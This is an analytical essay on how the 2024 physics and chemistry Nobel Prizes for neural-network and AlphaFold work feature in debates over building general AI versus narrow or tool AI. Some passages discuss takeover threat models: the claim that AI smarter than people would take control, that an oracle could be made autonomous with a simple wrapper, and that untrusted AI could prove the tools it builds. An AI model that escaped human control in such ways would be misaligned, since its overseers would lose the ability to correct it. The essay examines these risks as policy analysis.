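# The 2024 Nobel Prizes for AI work as evidence in debates about general AI

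## What the two prizes were awarded for

On successive days in October 2024, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded the Nobel Prize in Physics and half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work connected with artificial intelligence (AI). The physics prize came first, on 8 October, and went to John Hopfield of Princeton University and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, who shared 11 million Swedish kronor equally. In *They trained artificial neural networks using physics* (2024), the Academy cites them "for foundational discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks".

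The chemistry prize followed on 9 October, with two citations published in the Academy's *They cracked the code for proteins' amazing structures* (2024). Half went to David Baker of the University of Washington "for computational protein design". The other half went jointly to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind, Google's AI research division in London, "for protein structure prediction", so each received a quarter of the prize money. They had led the work on AlphaFold 2 ("AlphaFold" below), a 2020 program that predicts the shapes of protein molecules.

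### Narrow AI, general AI and tool AI

Narrow AI means a system built for one task or one family of tasks. AlphaFold, for example, predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, but it can't translate a letter. Artificial general intelligence (AGI, or general AI) means AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as people can. Definitions of AGI differ, sometimes in important ways. *Google DeepMind leaders Hassabis and Jumper win Nobel Prize for Chemistry* (Meyer and Kahn, 2024) describes DeepMind's mission as the creation of AGI, which it defines as a single system as smart as a human. This definition requires one system but doesn't specify what "smart" covers.

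Tool AI is AI that stays under human control as an instrument. The term describes who is in charge, so a tool AI could be very broad, although people often use the term to mean narrow AI. In the telephone interview recorded in the Nobel Prize's *Demis Hassabis* (2024), Hassabis, who runs a laboratory that aims to build AGI, said he hoped AI could become "the ultimate tool to help scientists" and gave AlphaFold as a first example. So a success for AI as a tool isn't automatically a success for narrow AI.

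The 2024 prizes entered the debate over whether anyone should build general AI, or whether narrow systems could deliver most of the benefits with less danger. One reason is AlphaFold, which is awkward for both sides because it is a narrow system that came out of a general-AI laboratory. Another is Hinton, who had left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, as Axios' *AI gets its Nobel moment* reported the week of the prizes. The prize gave him a much larger audience.

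### Hopfield's network and Hinton's extension of it

An artificial neural network is a model made of many simple connected units. The strengths of the connections, called weights, determine what the network does. A training procedure sets the weights from data, whereas in ordinary software a programmer writes out the steps. Hopfield, a physicist, asked in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (1982) whether a large collection of such units could do something useful that no single unit can do. He borrowed the mathematics of magnetic materials, in which each atom acts as a tiny magnet and pushes its neighbours to point one way or the other.

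Hopfield's network is an associative memory. It stores all its items across the same set of weights and can recover an item from a damaged or partial copy, whereas an ordinary computer stores each item at an address and uses that address to fetch it.

Three units are enough to see how. Let each unit take the value +1 or −1, and let the pattern to store be (+1, −1, +1). (Hopfield's own paper used 1 and 0, which changes the bookkeeping and little else.) For every pair of units i and j, set the weight to the product of their values in the pattern, w_ij = s_i s_j. Units that agree in the pattern get a weight of +1 and units that disagree get −1. The same weight applies in both directions. Now give every state of the network a number, called its energy by analogy with magnets:

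E = −(w₁₂s₁s₂ + w₁₃s₁s₃ + w₂₃s₂s₃)

The energy is low when the units agree and disagree in the way the weights call for. Suppose the second unit gets corrupted, so that the network starts from (+1, +1, +1):

| Pair of units | Weight | Product in the stored pattern (+1, −1, +1) | Product in the corrupted pattern (+1, +1, +1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| 1 and 3 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
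| 2 and 3 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Sum | | +3 | −1 |
| Energy (minus the sum) | | −3 | +1 |

To repair the pattern, the network updates its units one at a time. Each unit multiplies the values of the others by the connecting weights, adds the results, and takes the sign of the total as its new value. For the second unit the total is (−1)(+1) + (−1)(+1) = −2, so it switches to −1. This restores the stored pattern and lowers the energy from +1 to −3. The first and third units each have a total of zero in the corrupted state, and by the usual convention a unit with zero input keeps its value, so only the second unit changes, whatever the update order.

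The procedure works in larger networks because each switch lowers the energy. If h_i is the total input to unit i, the part of the energy that involves unit i is −s_i h_i. A switch gives s_i the same sign as h_i, which makes that part as low as possible. Since the network has finitely many states, the switching must eventually stop. Hopfield compared this to a ball rolling into the nearest valley of a landscape.

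The nearest valley may not be the right one. In the example, the mirror image of the pattern, (−1, +1, −1), also has energy −3, because the energy depends only on which units agree. A start from (−1, +1, +1), with two of the three units wrong, ends in the mirror image. Larger networks can hold several patterns at once by adding together the weights for each pattern, though Hopfield's first version could hold only a small number.

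Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski, a former student of Hopfield's, changed the network in the years 1983 to 1985 and named the result the Boltzmann machine, after the nineteenth-century physicist Ludwig Boltzmann. Hinton (2024), in *Boltzmann Machines*, his Nobel lecture, explained the change as the answer to two problems. One was that a Hopfield network only goes downhill, so it can get stuck in a poor valley. He and Sejnowski made the units noisy: a unit with a strongly positive input almost always turns on, while a unit with an input near zero behaves more like a coin toss. A network like this never comes to rest. What settles down is the share of time that it spends in each state, which follows Boltzmann's formula:

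P(state) ∝ e^(−E/T)

T is a "temperature" that sets the amount of noise. For the three units above, at T = 1, the stored pattern is e⁴ (about 55) times as probable as the corrupted one. The network spends about 47 percent of its time in the stored pattern, the same in its mirror image, and the remaining 5 percent or so in the other six states. At T = 4 the ratio falls to about 2.7, so the network favors the stored pattern much less strongly.

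The other problem was how to learn the weights. A Boltzmann machine has visible units, which hold the data (such as the pixels of an image), and hidden units, which don't correspond to anything in the data but can represent whatever underlies it. In Hinton's example, a line drawing of a cube, the visible units hold the flat lines and the hidden units could represent the solid edges that might have produced them. Nobody knows in advance what weights the hidden units need, so a formula like w_ij = s_i s_j can't set them.

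Hinton and Sejnowski's procedure has two phases. In the first phase, the visible units are set to real data, the network runs until its statistics settle, and the weight between each pair of units that are on together increases slightly. In the second phase, the network runs without data, and the weight between each pair that are on together decreases slightly. The two changes cancel once the network produces the same statistics without data as it does with data. It can then generate new examples of the kind it learned from, which makes it an early generative model.

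It was also, in Hinton's words, "much too slow", because each small adjustment requires the network to settle twice. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024) describes the machine as "initially of limited use". About seventeen years later, Hinton found that removing the connections among the hidden units, and among the visible ones, allowed a much faster approximate procedure. In 2006 he and his colleagues stacked these restricted machines to give a deep network, meaning one with many layers, a good starting point for further training. This improved speech recognition, and by 2012 Google was using such a system in production for Android phones. Researchers then found other ways to initialize deep networks and stopped using Boltzmann machines. Hinton calls the restricted machines "historical enzymes" because they helped the field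 through a change and then were no longer needed.

Present systems are very different from either invention. Physics Today's *Nobel Prize highlights neural networks' physics roots* (2024) explains that signals in current networks flow one way, from input through many layers to output. Engineers train these networks by backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight contributed to an error and adjusts it. Hinton also had a large part in that method, through a 1986 paper with David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams. Present networks are also much larger. Hopfield's 1982 network had 30 units and 435 connections, and his computer could not handle one with 100 units. The Nobel Prize's *They used physics to find patterns in information* (2024) compares this with large language models, the networks behind today's chatbots, which can have more than a trillion adjustable numbers.

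The word "enable" in the physics citation is a plausible historical claim, but it's hard to tell how much restricted Boltzmann machines mattered. Graham Taylor, a former student of Hinton's, told Physics Today it was arguable whether the powerful graphics chips that now train deep networks would have arrived anyway, but he thought things would at least have gone differently. Either way, the physics prize does little to settle an argument between narrow and general AI, because both AlphaFold and the chatbots are built on neural networks.

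### Protein structure prediction and protein design

Proteins do most of the chemical work in living things. A cell builds each one as a chain of amino acids, using 20 common kinds, and the chain then folds into a three-dimensional shape that determines what the protein can do. Christian Anfinsen, who won the chemistry prize in 1972, found that the sequence of amino acids determines the shape. In principle, then, a chemist should be able to work out the shape from the sequence, which is called protein structure prediction. Trying every possible shape is infeasible because a chain of only 100 amino acids could take on something like 10⁴⁷ of them. Measuring the shape in a laboratory works, but it is slow. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Computational Protein Design and Protein Structure Prediction* (2024) reports over 200 million known protein sequences but only about 200,000 structures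 in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimental results. AlphaFold, a neural network that DeepMind trained on that archive, came close to experimental accuracy for most of the proteins in a blind test in 2020, and DeepMind later used it to predict shapes for nearly all of the 200 million.

Baker's half of the prize was for protein design, the reverse problem of finding a sequence that will fold into a chosen shape. In 2003 Baker and his colleagues published Top7, a protein of 93 amino acids with a fold that was not in the Protein Data Bank and a sequence unlike any known in nature. They made it in the laboratory, measured it with X-rays, and found that its shape matched the design.

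Baker's program, Rosetta, designed Top7 without machine learning. It pieced together short fragments of known protein structures and tried random changes in search of low energy. This was energy in the ordinary physical sense, which the program calculated from the attraction and repulsion between atoms, hydrogen bonds and the effect of the surrounding water. The fragments came from the Protein Data Bank, but no neural network was trained on them. Scientific American's *AI Comes to the Nobels* states that the honoured design work did not employ machine learning.

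Baker described his work in similar terms. In the Nobel Prize's *David Baker* (2024), an interview from the day of the award, he spoke of many years of "physically based methods" and called AlphaFold a wake-up call to the power of deep learning. His group took up neural networks after 2020, and some press coverage credited him with RoseTTAFold, a prediction program from that later period. The Academy also praised the proteins his laboratory has made since 2003 and included pictures of some from as late as 2024, so the line between the work it honored and his later AI work is slightly unclear. But the breakthrough it singled out is Top7. About one and a half of the two prizes were therefore for AI.

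### What the committees wrote about general AI

The press releases for the physics and chemistry prizes don't mention general AI, and neither do the longer scientific papers that the two committees published with them or the two accounts for lay readers. *They have revealed proteins' secrets through computing and artificial intelligence* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2024) comes closest. Its short biography of Hassabis explains that he saw beating the champion at the board game Go as a means of developing better AI models, but it doesn't mention that DeepMind's declared aim is AGI.

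The committees' opinions of AI were mostly admiring. The chemistry committee called AlphaFold "the first real scientific breakthrough of artificial intelligence", and the physics committee called it the most spectacular scientific result so far from deep learning. Looking ahead, the physics committee wrote that humanity has a new item in its toolbox and that the consequences depend on how people choose to use it. This remark comes from the conclusion of a paper on the history of neural networks, and the committee didn't compare tools with anything else, which limits its value to supporters of tool AI. The popular account of the physics prize contains a passing remark that computers cannot think and half a sentence on the ethical debate over AI.

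At a press conference on the day of his award, Hassabis said it was interesting that the committee had "decided to make a statement" by pairing the two prizes, according to Axios. If the Academy did mean to make a statement, the published papers support only the modest claim that neural networks have become important to science. Other people have made larger claims. Some hold that the prizes vindicate the laboratories trying to build general AI, since one of them made AlphaFold. Others hold that AlphaFold proves narrow tools can deliver the scientific benefits without a general system. Hinton used his prize to warn that the technology he had helped to found could end in catastrophe.

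## The case that the prizes vindicate laboratories building general AI

The case for the laboratories rests on the chemistry prize. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. DeepMind, a laboratory whose founders wanted to build AGI, produced AlphaFold, and AlphaFold won two of its scientists a Nobel Prize.
2. DeepMind's research towards general AI made AlphaFold possible. Without it, the result would have come later or not at all.
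3. The generality of that research is what mattered, so more general systems should produce more results like AlphaFold, in more fields.

Conclusion: anyone who wants such results has a good reason to support the laboratories building general AI.

Nobody disputes premise 1. Premise 2 is a historical claim that depends on how DeepMind built AlphaFold. Premise 3 is a forecast. Supporters who think the laboratories should press ahead must also believe that the benefits outweigh the dangers.

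### Who has used the prize this way

*AI will help us understand the very fabric of reality* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2024), published in Fortune about six weeks after the award, made the fullest version of this case. Hassabis and James Manyika, who oversees research at Google, began with DeepMind's mission of building AGI, "a system that can perform almost any cognitive task at a human level". They wrote that such a system held the promise of helping people understand the world better. After DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat a world champion at the board game Go in 2016, they "felt the techniques and methods were in place" to start on open problems in science. Protein folding was at the top of the list, and AlphaFold and the Nobel Prize followed.

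In his Nobel lecture in December 2024, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, Hassabis (2024) called game-playing AI "a critical stepping stone" and thanked the teams behind AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero along with the AlphaFold team. Near the end he described AGI as "the ultimate general-purpose tool to help us understand the universe". In a talk reported in the University of Cambridge's *Driving scientific discovery with AI* in March 2025, he recalled DeepMind's original plan to solve artificial intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. By June 2026, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he thought the "broad arcs" of the founding plan had gone "unbelievably well".

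Manyika returned to the subject in *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. In his introduction to the conversation *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), he called AlphaFold the "first proof point" for Hassabis's vision. The table shows which premises each of the four main texts contains.

| Text | 1. An AGI laboratory made AlphaFold | 2. Its general research made this possible | 3. More general systems will do more |
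|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis and Manyika, essay, November 2024 | Stated | Stated: the techniques were ready after Go | Stated as a promise |
| Hassabis, Nobel lecture, December 2024 | Stated | Implicit: games were a stepping stone | Partly stated: AGI is the ultimate tool |
| University of Cambridge, talk by Hassabis, March 2025 | Stated | Stated: techniques from games were mature enough | Partly stated: AGI is the ultimate tool |
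| Hassabis and Manyika, conversation, 2026 | Implicit | Implicit | Stated as a hope for 2050 |

Supporters usually leave out the step from AlphaFold to premise 3, and the phrase "proof point" makes the omission easy to miss. Manyika's vision was of using AI to solve problems in science, and in the Nobel lecture AlphaFold was a proof point for "digital biology", the study of living things as information-processing systems. Someone could accept both descriptions and still doubt that anybody needs AGI.

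Other reactions to the prize were broader and vaguer. Meyer and Kahn reported that DeepMind's team called it "a monumental achievement for AI, for computational biology, and science itself". Jumper was more specific and credited a field much older than DeepMind, saying at the press conference that the prize "represents the promise of computational biology", according to The Next Web's *AI is changing science* (2024). Sir Adrian Smith, president of the Royal Society, saw "a clear recognition of AI's transformative role in science", in a statement carried by the Society's *Sir Demis Hassabis CBE FREng FRS awarded Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2024* (2024). A supporter of narrow AI could have made any of these compliments to AI.

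Google has also cited the prize to governments. In a policy paper for Australia, it wrote that AI "featured prominently in the breakthroughs recognised by all five winners" of the physics and chemistry prizes. This overstates AI's role in Baker's work, since his group designed Top7 without machine learning. Google DeepMind cited the prize in a text on the Genesis Mission, a US government programme for AI in science, while proposing research with the national laboratories on fusion, new materials and earth science. In the same text, DeepMind called Brookhaven National Laboratory's work on the Protein Data Bank "crucial" to AlphaFold, thereby giving part of the credit to a public archive. In its comments on the US AI Action Plan, Google called AI "a breakthrough in how we make breakthroughs". These arguments do not depend on general AI, since a government could accept them all and fund only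 narrow systems.

Some of the press went further than the company. *Nobel win for Google DeepMind cofounder shows progress* (Lazzaro, 2024) linked the award to a 2014 interview in which Hassabis dreamed of "AI scientists" that could generate and test new hypotheses about disease. AlphaFold does neither. A 2025 TIME profile called the 2024 prizes the first to recognize AI's contribution to science and added that, if Hassabis gets his way, "they won't be the last".

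### From AlphaFold to more general systems

Hassabis has an argument that could support premise 3, though he presents it as a conjecture. Go and protein folding both involve too many possibilities for any computer to check. Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions, and by the estimate in his lecture a typical protein could take on about 10³⁰⁰ shapes. (Such estimates depend heavily on the assumptions, and the Academy's, for a short chain, was far lower.) In both cases, he said, DeepMind trained a neural network to model the problem and used the model to guide the search towards a good answer, so the program considered only a tiny fraction of the possibilities. He thinks many other problems fit this description.

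AlphaFold finds good approximations of protein shapes on ordinary computers, even though proteins are quantum systems and might be expected to require a quantum simulation. From this Hassabis conjectured in the lecture that a classical learning algorithm, meaning one that runs on ordinary computers, can efficiently discover and model any pattern found in nature. If he is right, protein folding is one of a great many problems that such algorithms could solve. At Cambridge he went directly from this conjecture to his belief that "AGI built in this way" could be the ultimate tool for understanding the universe.

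AlphaFold only weakly supports this idea. Proteins are a favourable case because evolution has kept chains that fold reliably, and biologists had already measured about 170,000 structures that a network could learn from. Hassabis also accepts that there are limits, and said in the *Daedalus* conversation that he suspects some problems can't be solved in a practical amount of time on ordinary computers.

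Even if the conjecture is true, it doesn't settle whether the learning should happen in one general system or in many narrow ones. DeepMind's record so far fits many narrow systems at least as well. In their Fortune essay, Hassabis and Manyika listed work on plasma in fusion reactors, matrix multiplication, new materials and weather forecasting. That work is good evidence that a few general methods carry over to many fields, but researchers can use those methods to build a separate narrow system for each problem.

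In January 2025, Hassabis told Albergotti (2025), in *Demis Hassabis on what’s next after his Nobel Prize*, that AlphaFold "needs its own bespoke architecture", and that many deep scientific problems would too until general models become "truly, fully general". He expected general models to replace such systems eventually, with a single model covering drug discovery as systems approach AGI. Hassabis had the most reason to see AlphaFold as a success for general AI, but he described it as a specialised system built on general-purpose algorithms.

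Better evidence for premise 3 has to come from general models themselves. In the *Daedalus* conversation, Hassabis pointed to Deep Think, a version of Google's general-purpose model Gemini, which had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best high-school students. Results like this are direct evidence about whether general systems can do intellectual work in science and mathematics, regardless of who won the 2024 chemistry prize.

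### Hassabis's caution about what AI could do

On the day of the award, Hassabis himself played down AI's part in science. He said at the press conference that it was "far too premature" to talk about AI being involved in all prizes. Axios reported him as saying that human ingenuity comes first, in asking the question and developing the hypothesis, and that AI systems "can't do any of that". He said that for now AI just analysed data.

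This was an accurate description of AlphaFold. In his Nobel lecture Hassabis listed what makes a problem suitable for AI: an enormous space of possible answers, a clear measure of success, and either plenty of data or a good simulator. People had supplied all of this for protein folding. Chemists had posed the question about fifty years earlier, experimenters had filled the Protein Data Bank, and since 1994 a contest called CASP had scored programs' predictions against newly measured structures. AlphaFold therefore shows what AI can do once people have chosen and prepared a problem. Under Premise 3, much of the benefit of general AI would come from systems that can also choose and prepare problems, and AlphaFold offers no evidence about such systems.

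He still held this view in the *Daedalus* conversation, published in early 2026, where he called asking the right question the hardest part of science and said that AI systems didn't yet have the creativity for it. He proposed testing this by training a system only on what people knew in 1910 and seeing whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. In June 2026 he still described learning to pose questions as AI's next hurdle, according to *让AI像爱因斯坦？* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal Sina (新浪网).

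### Whether the aim caused the result

The simplest objection to the whole argument is that a laboratory's discoveries may have nothing to do with its declared aim. Several old universities were founded largely to train clergy, and nobody treats that purpose as the reason they later won physics prizes. If the case for the laboratories rested only on premise 1, this objection would defeat it.

Supporters have a reasonable answer in premise 2. They claim that DeepMind worked on games because it wanted general learning systems, and that this work gave it techniques and people that it then turned to proteins. The original aim matters because a company that cared only about biology would have had little reason to spend years on Atari games and Go. This answer makes the argument much stronger, because historians can check each step by asking which techniques AlphaFold used, who brought them, and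 whether they came from the games work or elsewhere.

A harder objection to answer is that Hassabis's interest in science could explain both DeepMind's pursuit of AGI and its choice to work on proteins. He told Albergotti that he first came across protein folding as an undergraduate, well before DeepMind existed, and found it fascinating. He has also said for years that he went into AI to help scientists. A founder with the same interest, the same talent for recruiting and Google's money, but no plan to build AGI, might have produced something like AlphaFold anyway. To rule this out, a supporter has to show that the work on general AI contributed something such a founder would have lacked, and can't do so by citing DeepMind's mission statement or the prize.

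### "Nobel laureate" as a measure of future AI

In October 2024, the same month as the prizes, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields" could arrive as early as 2026. His co-founder Jack Clark later predicted that systems whose intellectual abilities "match or exceed Nobel Prize winners" would arrive in late 2026 or early 2027.

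These forecasts use Nobel laureates as a standard for measuring AI. They would mean the same if the Academy had never honoured any work on AI, and the 2024 awards make them no more likely to be true. The Academy gave the prize to two people for making AlphaFold, but saying "AI won a Nobel Prize" makes the award sound like a step towards AI being as good as a Nobel Prize winner. Laureates are also an odd standard because they are usually outstanding in one field, so a system that beat them in most fields would be well beyond any human scientist.

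In *Nobel Prizes and The AI Hype Hall of Fame*, the AI critic Gary Marcus collected both predictions in 2025 and called them absurd. He compared them with Hinton's 2016 remark that deep learning would outdo radiologists within five years. Nine years later, Marcus wrote, it hadn't replaced a single radiologist as far as he knew. He expected AI to be useful to future laureates, as databases and calculators are, but he highly doubted that it would conceive and carry out Nobel-calibre work by itself within a few years. He pointed out that human scientists still chose the research goals even in the best AI-assisted projects.

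Marcus's point about who chooses the goals is close to what Hassabis said at the press conference. Marcus's examples of what models couldn't do, such as reliably solving river-crossing puzzles, are from early 2025 and don't show what the systems of late 2026 can do. The dates that Amodei and Clark gave have arrived, so readers can check their forecasts against what current systems can do.

### Hassabis's forecast in autumn 2026

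Hassabis has since shortened his forecast for AGI. In June 2026 he gave three to five years, according to *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site The Paper (澎湃新闻). In October he told The Wall Street Journal that he expected AGI within two to three years. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said, as quoted in Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

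His definition of AGI is demanding. It requires a system to have all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind, which he takes to include coming up with original hypotheses. This is hard to reconcile with the *Daedalus* conversation, where he said that hypotheses would come from human experts for "the next decade or so". Either he changed his mind in less than a year or he is applying the definition more loosely.

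The Paper gives progress at Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company that Hassabis founded to build on AlphaFold, as one reason for his shorter timeline. It doesn't quote him making that connection. The connection would be weak, because better drug-design software is evidence about drug design and could arrive on schedule while general systems stalled, or the reverse.

Medicine also matters to his case because it could build public support. He told the Journal that people may soon start to feel AI's benefits directly in their lives, and he expects this to happen first in health. On curing cancer, he said he saw "hard things, but not impossible things". A cure would probably win over more people than a database of protein shapes, however useful to biologists. But if the cure came from a specialised system like those he described to Albergotti, it would do no more to support premise 3 than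 AlphaFold did.

Hassabis does not treat the benefits as settling the question of danger either. In July 2026 he called for a US-led watchdog that could screen the most advanced models and coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if dangers mounted. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) introduced him as "the Nobel laureate behind Gemini", so the prize served as a credential for the speaker. In October he told the Journal that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation", which is compatible with wanting a watchdog but emphasizes the harm that bad regulation can do.

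In the same interview he repeated DeepMind's plan: "Step one, solve intelligence. Step two, solve everything else." AlphaFold doesn't fit this order well, because DeepMind solved a fifty-year-old problem in biology when step one was still far from finished. Hassabis had noticed this himself. Shortly after the award, he told Axios that "we don't have to wait" for AGI, and that AI was now mature enough to help with scientific discovery and could already "revolutionize drug discovery".

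## The case that the prizes show narrow tools are enough

Opponents of building AGI cite AlphaFold too. Hassabis presents it as an early product of a laboratory on its way to general AI, while they point out that AlphaFold itself isn't general at all. Their argument goes like this:

1. AI's most honoured scientific result came from a system with no general abilities and no goals of its own.
2. Researchers can build similar systems for other important problems.
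3. Such systems don't carry the main danger of AGI, which is that people lose control of it.

Conclusion: people can have the benefits of AI without the risks of AGI.

The description of AlphaFold is fair, because AlphaFold doesn't choose which protein to work on or act on the answer. But the phrase "the benefits" is ambiguous, because it can mean some of the benefits or nearly all of them.

The weak claim is that some great benefits of AI don't require AGI. AlphaFold establishes this, because one good example is enough, and Hassabis himself agrees. The strong claim is that nearly all the benefits can come without AGI. This claim covers every field in which AI might be useful, so one success in a field that suited AI unusually well doesn't establish it.

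The weak claim is still useful against the argument that a country must accept AGI or go without AI's help altogether. But a government deciding whether to forbid AGI would also want to know what it was giving up. That might be very little or most of what AI could ever do for people, and the weak claim is compatible with both.

### Tegmark's case for tool AI

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that works to steer technology away from large-scale risks, used the prize in this way on 10 October 2024, the day after the chemistry award. *FLI Statement on Nobel Prize Winners* (Aguirre, 2024), by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and FLI's executive director, congratulated all five laureates. It presented AlphaFold as an example of what people gain when developers carefully apply narrow AI and today's general-purpose systems to particular problems, and contrasted this with a race towards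 riskier models that nobody understands. The mention of general-purpose systems is a little odd, since AlphaFold isn't one and its success is no evidence about them.

FLI's president, the MIT professor Max Tegmark, was blunter three days later, writing in *The Hopium Wars* that "Tool AI just won the Nobel Prize for its potential to revolutionize medicine" (Tegmark, 2024). The Academy had actually honoured protein structure prediction, which DeepMind had already achieved, while the medical benefits were still only hoped for.

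In his essay, Tegmark argues against a strategy that its supporters call the "entente", in which democracies race to build powerful AI before China does. He thinks nobody can win this race, because developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. He wants governments to set safety standards for AI instead, as they do for drugs and aircraft, and to let companies go "full steam ahead" with any tool that meets them. AGI would have to wait until its developers could show with numbers that it was safe. His models for this are jet engines and nuclear reactors, and he gives their permitted failure rates as below 0.0001 percent per hour for jet engines and per year for reactors.

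Tegmark claims that tool AI can accomplish almost everything that people are currently excited about using AI for, including safer roads, cleaner energy and customized education. However, he defines tool AI as AI "that we can control and that helps us accomplish specific goals". He writes that AGI doesn't currently qualify because nobody knows how to control it, so a controllable AGI presumably would. He therefore disagrees with the laboratories about whether people must learn to control AGI before building it. AlphaFold is a good example of a controllable system, but it was never going to be hard to control, and it can't show how much more general a system could become and still be controllable.

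Tegmark made his case at Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon, on 12 November 2024. According to Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI*, he told the audience that tool AI could give people an inspiring future as long as nobody built AGI, "which is unnecessary, undesirable and preventable". He argued that AGI is unnecessary because tool AI can cure diseases, prevent accidents and help with climate change. He considers it undesirable because he believes machines smarter than people will take control, and he sees no evidence that anyone could stop them. He thinks it is preventable because no government, including China's, has an incentive to build something that would take away its own power. He wants the United States and China each to adopt safety standards at home and then press other countries to do the same.

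AlphaFold is relevant only to the claim that AGI is "unnecessary". Someone could accept that AGI is unnecessary for most purposes and still think that governments cannot prevent it.

During the talk, Tegmark asked who wanted AI to help cure diseases, and many people raised their hands. When he asked who wanted AI that would make humans economically obsolete and replace them, he saw no hands. He didn't ask whether people would still refuse AGI if it were the only way to get some of the cures. That question would have been harder, and the answer matters a great deal if the strong claim is false.

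Tegmark also compared AGI to human cloning. Nobody would believe that all biotechnology, including cloning, must stay unregulated or society would lose its vaccines. The comparison supports the weak claim well, because governments have restricted one branch of biotechnology and kept the rest. But it works only if the branches can be separated. Nobody needed to clone a human being to make vaccines, whereas Hassabis says that AlphaFold grew out of research towards AGI. How much AlphaFold owed to that research is a historical question, and Tegmark's argument depends on the answer more than he acknowledges.

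His technical proposal has a similar weak point. People would write down what a tool must do, and a powerful AI that they don't trust would build the tool and prove mathematically that it meets the specification. People or simple programs could then check the proof, which is much easier than finding one. This is a clever way to get reliable software from an unreliable source, but it requires a very capable AI, which somebody has to keep under control while it builds the tool. The method also suits some tools better than others. A proof could establish that a program never connects to the internet, but not that AlphaFold's predicted shape for a protein is right, which people have to check against an experiment.

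### Aguirre's test of autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre (2025) gives a more detailed account of where the line between tools and AGI should go. *Keep the Future Human*, an essay published in March 2025, reads the letters of AGI as autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Full AGI has all three at or above the level of top human experts, which is a much higher standard than doing most intellectual tasks about as well as people can. Aguirre thinks the combination is what would allow machines to replace people wholesale, and he wants governments to "close the gates" to it.

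*Engineering the future*, the web edition of the ninth chapter of the essay *Keep The Future Human*, treats systems with only one of the properties as the least worrying. Systems with two are more useful and riskier, and need much more careful management. The table applies the test to the essay's examples and to AlphaFold.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot that bids in auctions | High | Low | Low |
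| Small language model | Low | High | Low |
| AlphaGo | Low | Low | High |
| AlphaFold | Low | Low | High |
| "Oracle" that only answers questions | Low | High | High |
| Full AGI | High | High | High |

AlphaFold falls in the safest group, next to AlphaGo. It is far better than any person at predicting protein shapes, but it has almost no autonomy and can't do anything else. Aguirre lists it as an example of narrow AI and notes in a footnote that it used only about a hundred-thousandth as much computation as GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. He estimates that training GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, which would put AlphaFold at about 2 × 10²⁰. His main proposal is a legal cap on the computation used to train and run AI. Because AlphaFold used so little, a cap strict enough to stop AGI could still allow a great many systems like it.

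His list of terms has a separate entry for Tool AI, which is a wider category. It combines narrow systems with general-purpose AI of about human level, under guaranteed control, and his examples include advanced coding assistants. He defines a guarantee as a number for the probability of failure and a reason to believe that number. He hopes to get such guarantees from mathematical proofs about programs, an idea he credits to Tegmark, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and others. He wrote that, as of early 2025, such proofs were possible only for quite short programs and simple properties.

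Aguirre uses a heading in the chapter to make the strong claim that tool AI can yield "(almost) everything humanity wants, without AGI". He supports it partly by noting that narrow systems are already superhuman at tasks such as scientific prediction. He also argues that tools can speed up existing experts. The world has plenty of nuclear physicists, for example, so AI can help advance their field without being able to do their whole job. And he thinks people have barely begun to use the AI they have. He quotes Michael Webb, an economist formerly at DeepMind, as saying that GPT-4-sized models could power "20 or 30 years of incredible economic growth" even if nobody trained a bigger one.

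Webb was talking about language models, which are general-purpose systems, so much of Aguirre's evidence for the strong claim is not about AlphaFold.

The phrase "tool AI" tends to hide a trade-off between safety and usefulness. If it means only narrow systems, the promise of safety is believable, but it's hard to see how such systems could provide almost everything people want from AI. Including general assistants that write code and do research makes that strong claim much more plausible, but the promise of safety less so. In his chapter, Aguirre answers the question of whether such tools are manageable with "a clear...maybe". He expects them to give criminals expert help, for example with chemical weapons, and to impersonate people, displace workers and manipulate users. These are mostly dangers of general-purpose tools, and AlphaFold presents hardly any of them.

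He also admits that the line between tools and AGI is hard to maintain. Pushing a system far on one of the three properties tends to increase the others, and a highly general and capable system might be easy to make autonomous. For instance, an oracle that plans projects well could become autonomous with the addition of a simple program that carries out each step and reports the result. AlphaFold is much further from that line, because no simple addition would make it an agent in the world at large. This is the best reason to prefer AI that is actually narrow, and a stronger argument from AlphaFold than its Nobel Prize.

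The prize plays a small part in FLI's later work. Nextgov's account of the Lisbon talk doesn't mention it. Future of Life Institute's *Tool AI > Uncontrollable AGI*, a newsletter from later that month, promotes the talk and calls Hinton an "AI Nobel Laureate" while quoting his warning that AI will take control. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre mentions the physics prize as one of Hinton's credentials and uses AlphaFold simply as an example. FLI made the claim that the chemistry prize favours tools mainly in the week of the awards.

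### What it would cost to wait

If the strong claim is false, Tegmark and Aguirre can still argue that people should wait for the large benefits that only AGI would bring. Tegmark writes that waiting "another couple of decades" would be worth it. Aguirre concedes that cures for all diseases would take longer without AGI, and calls this "a real cost", but he thinks almost everyone would still get the rewards eventually, whereas a catastrophe could be permanent.

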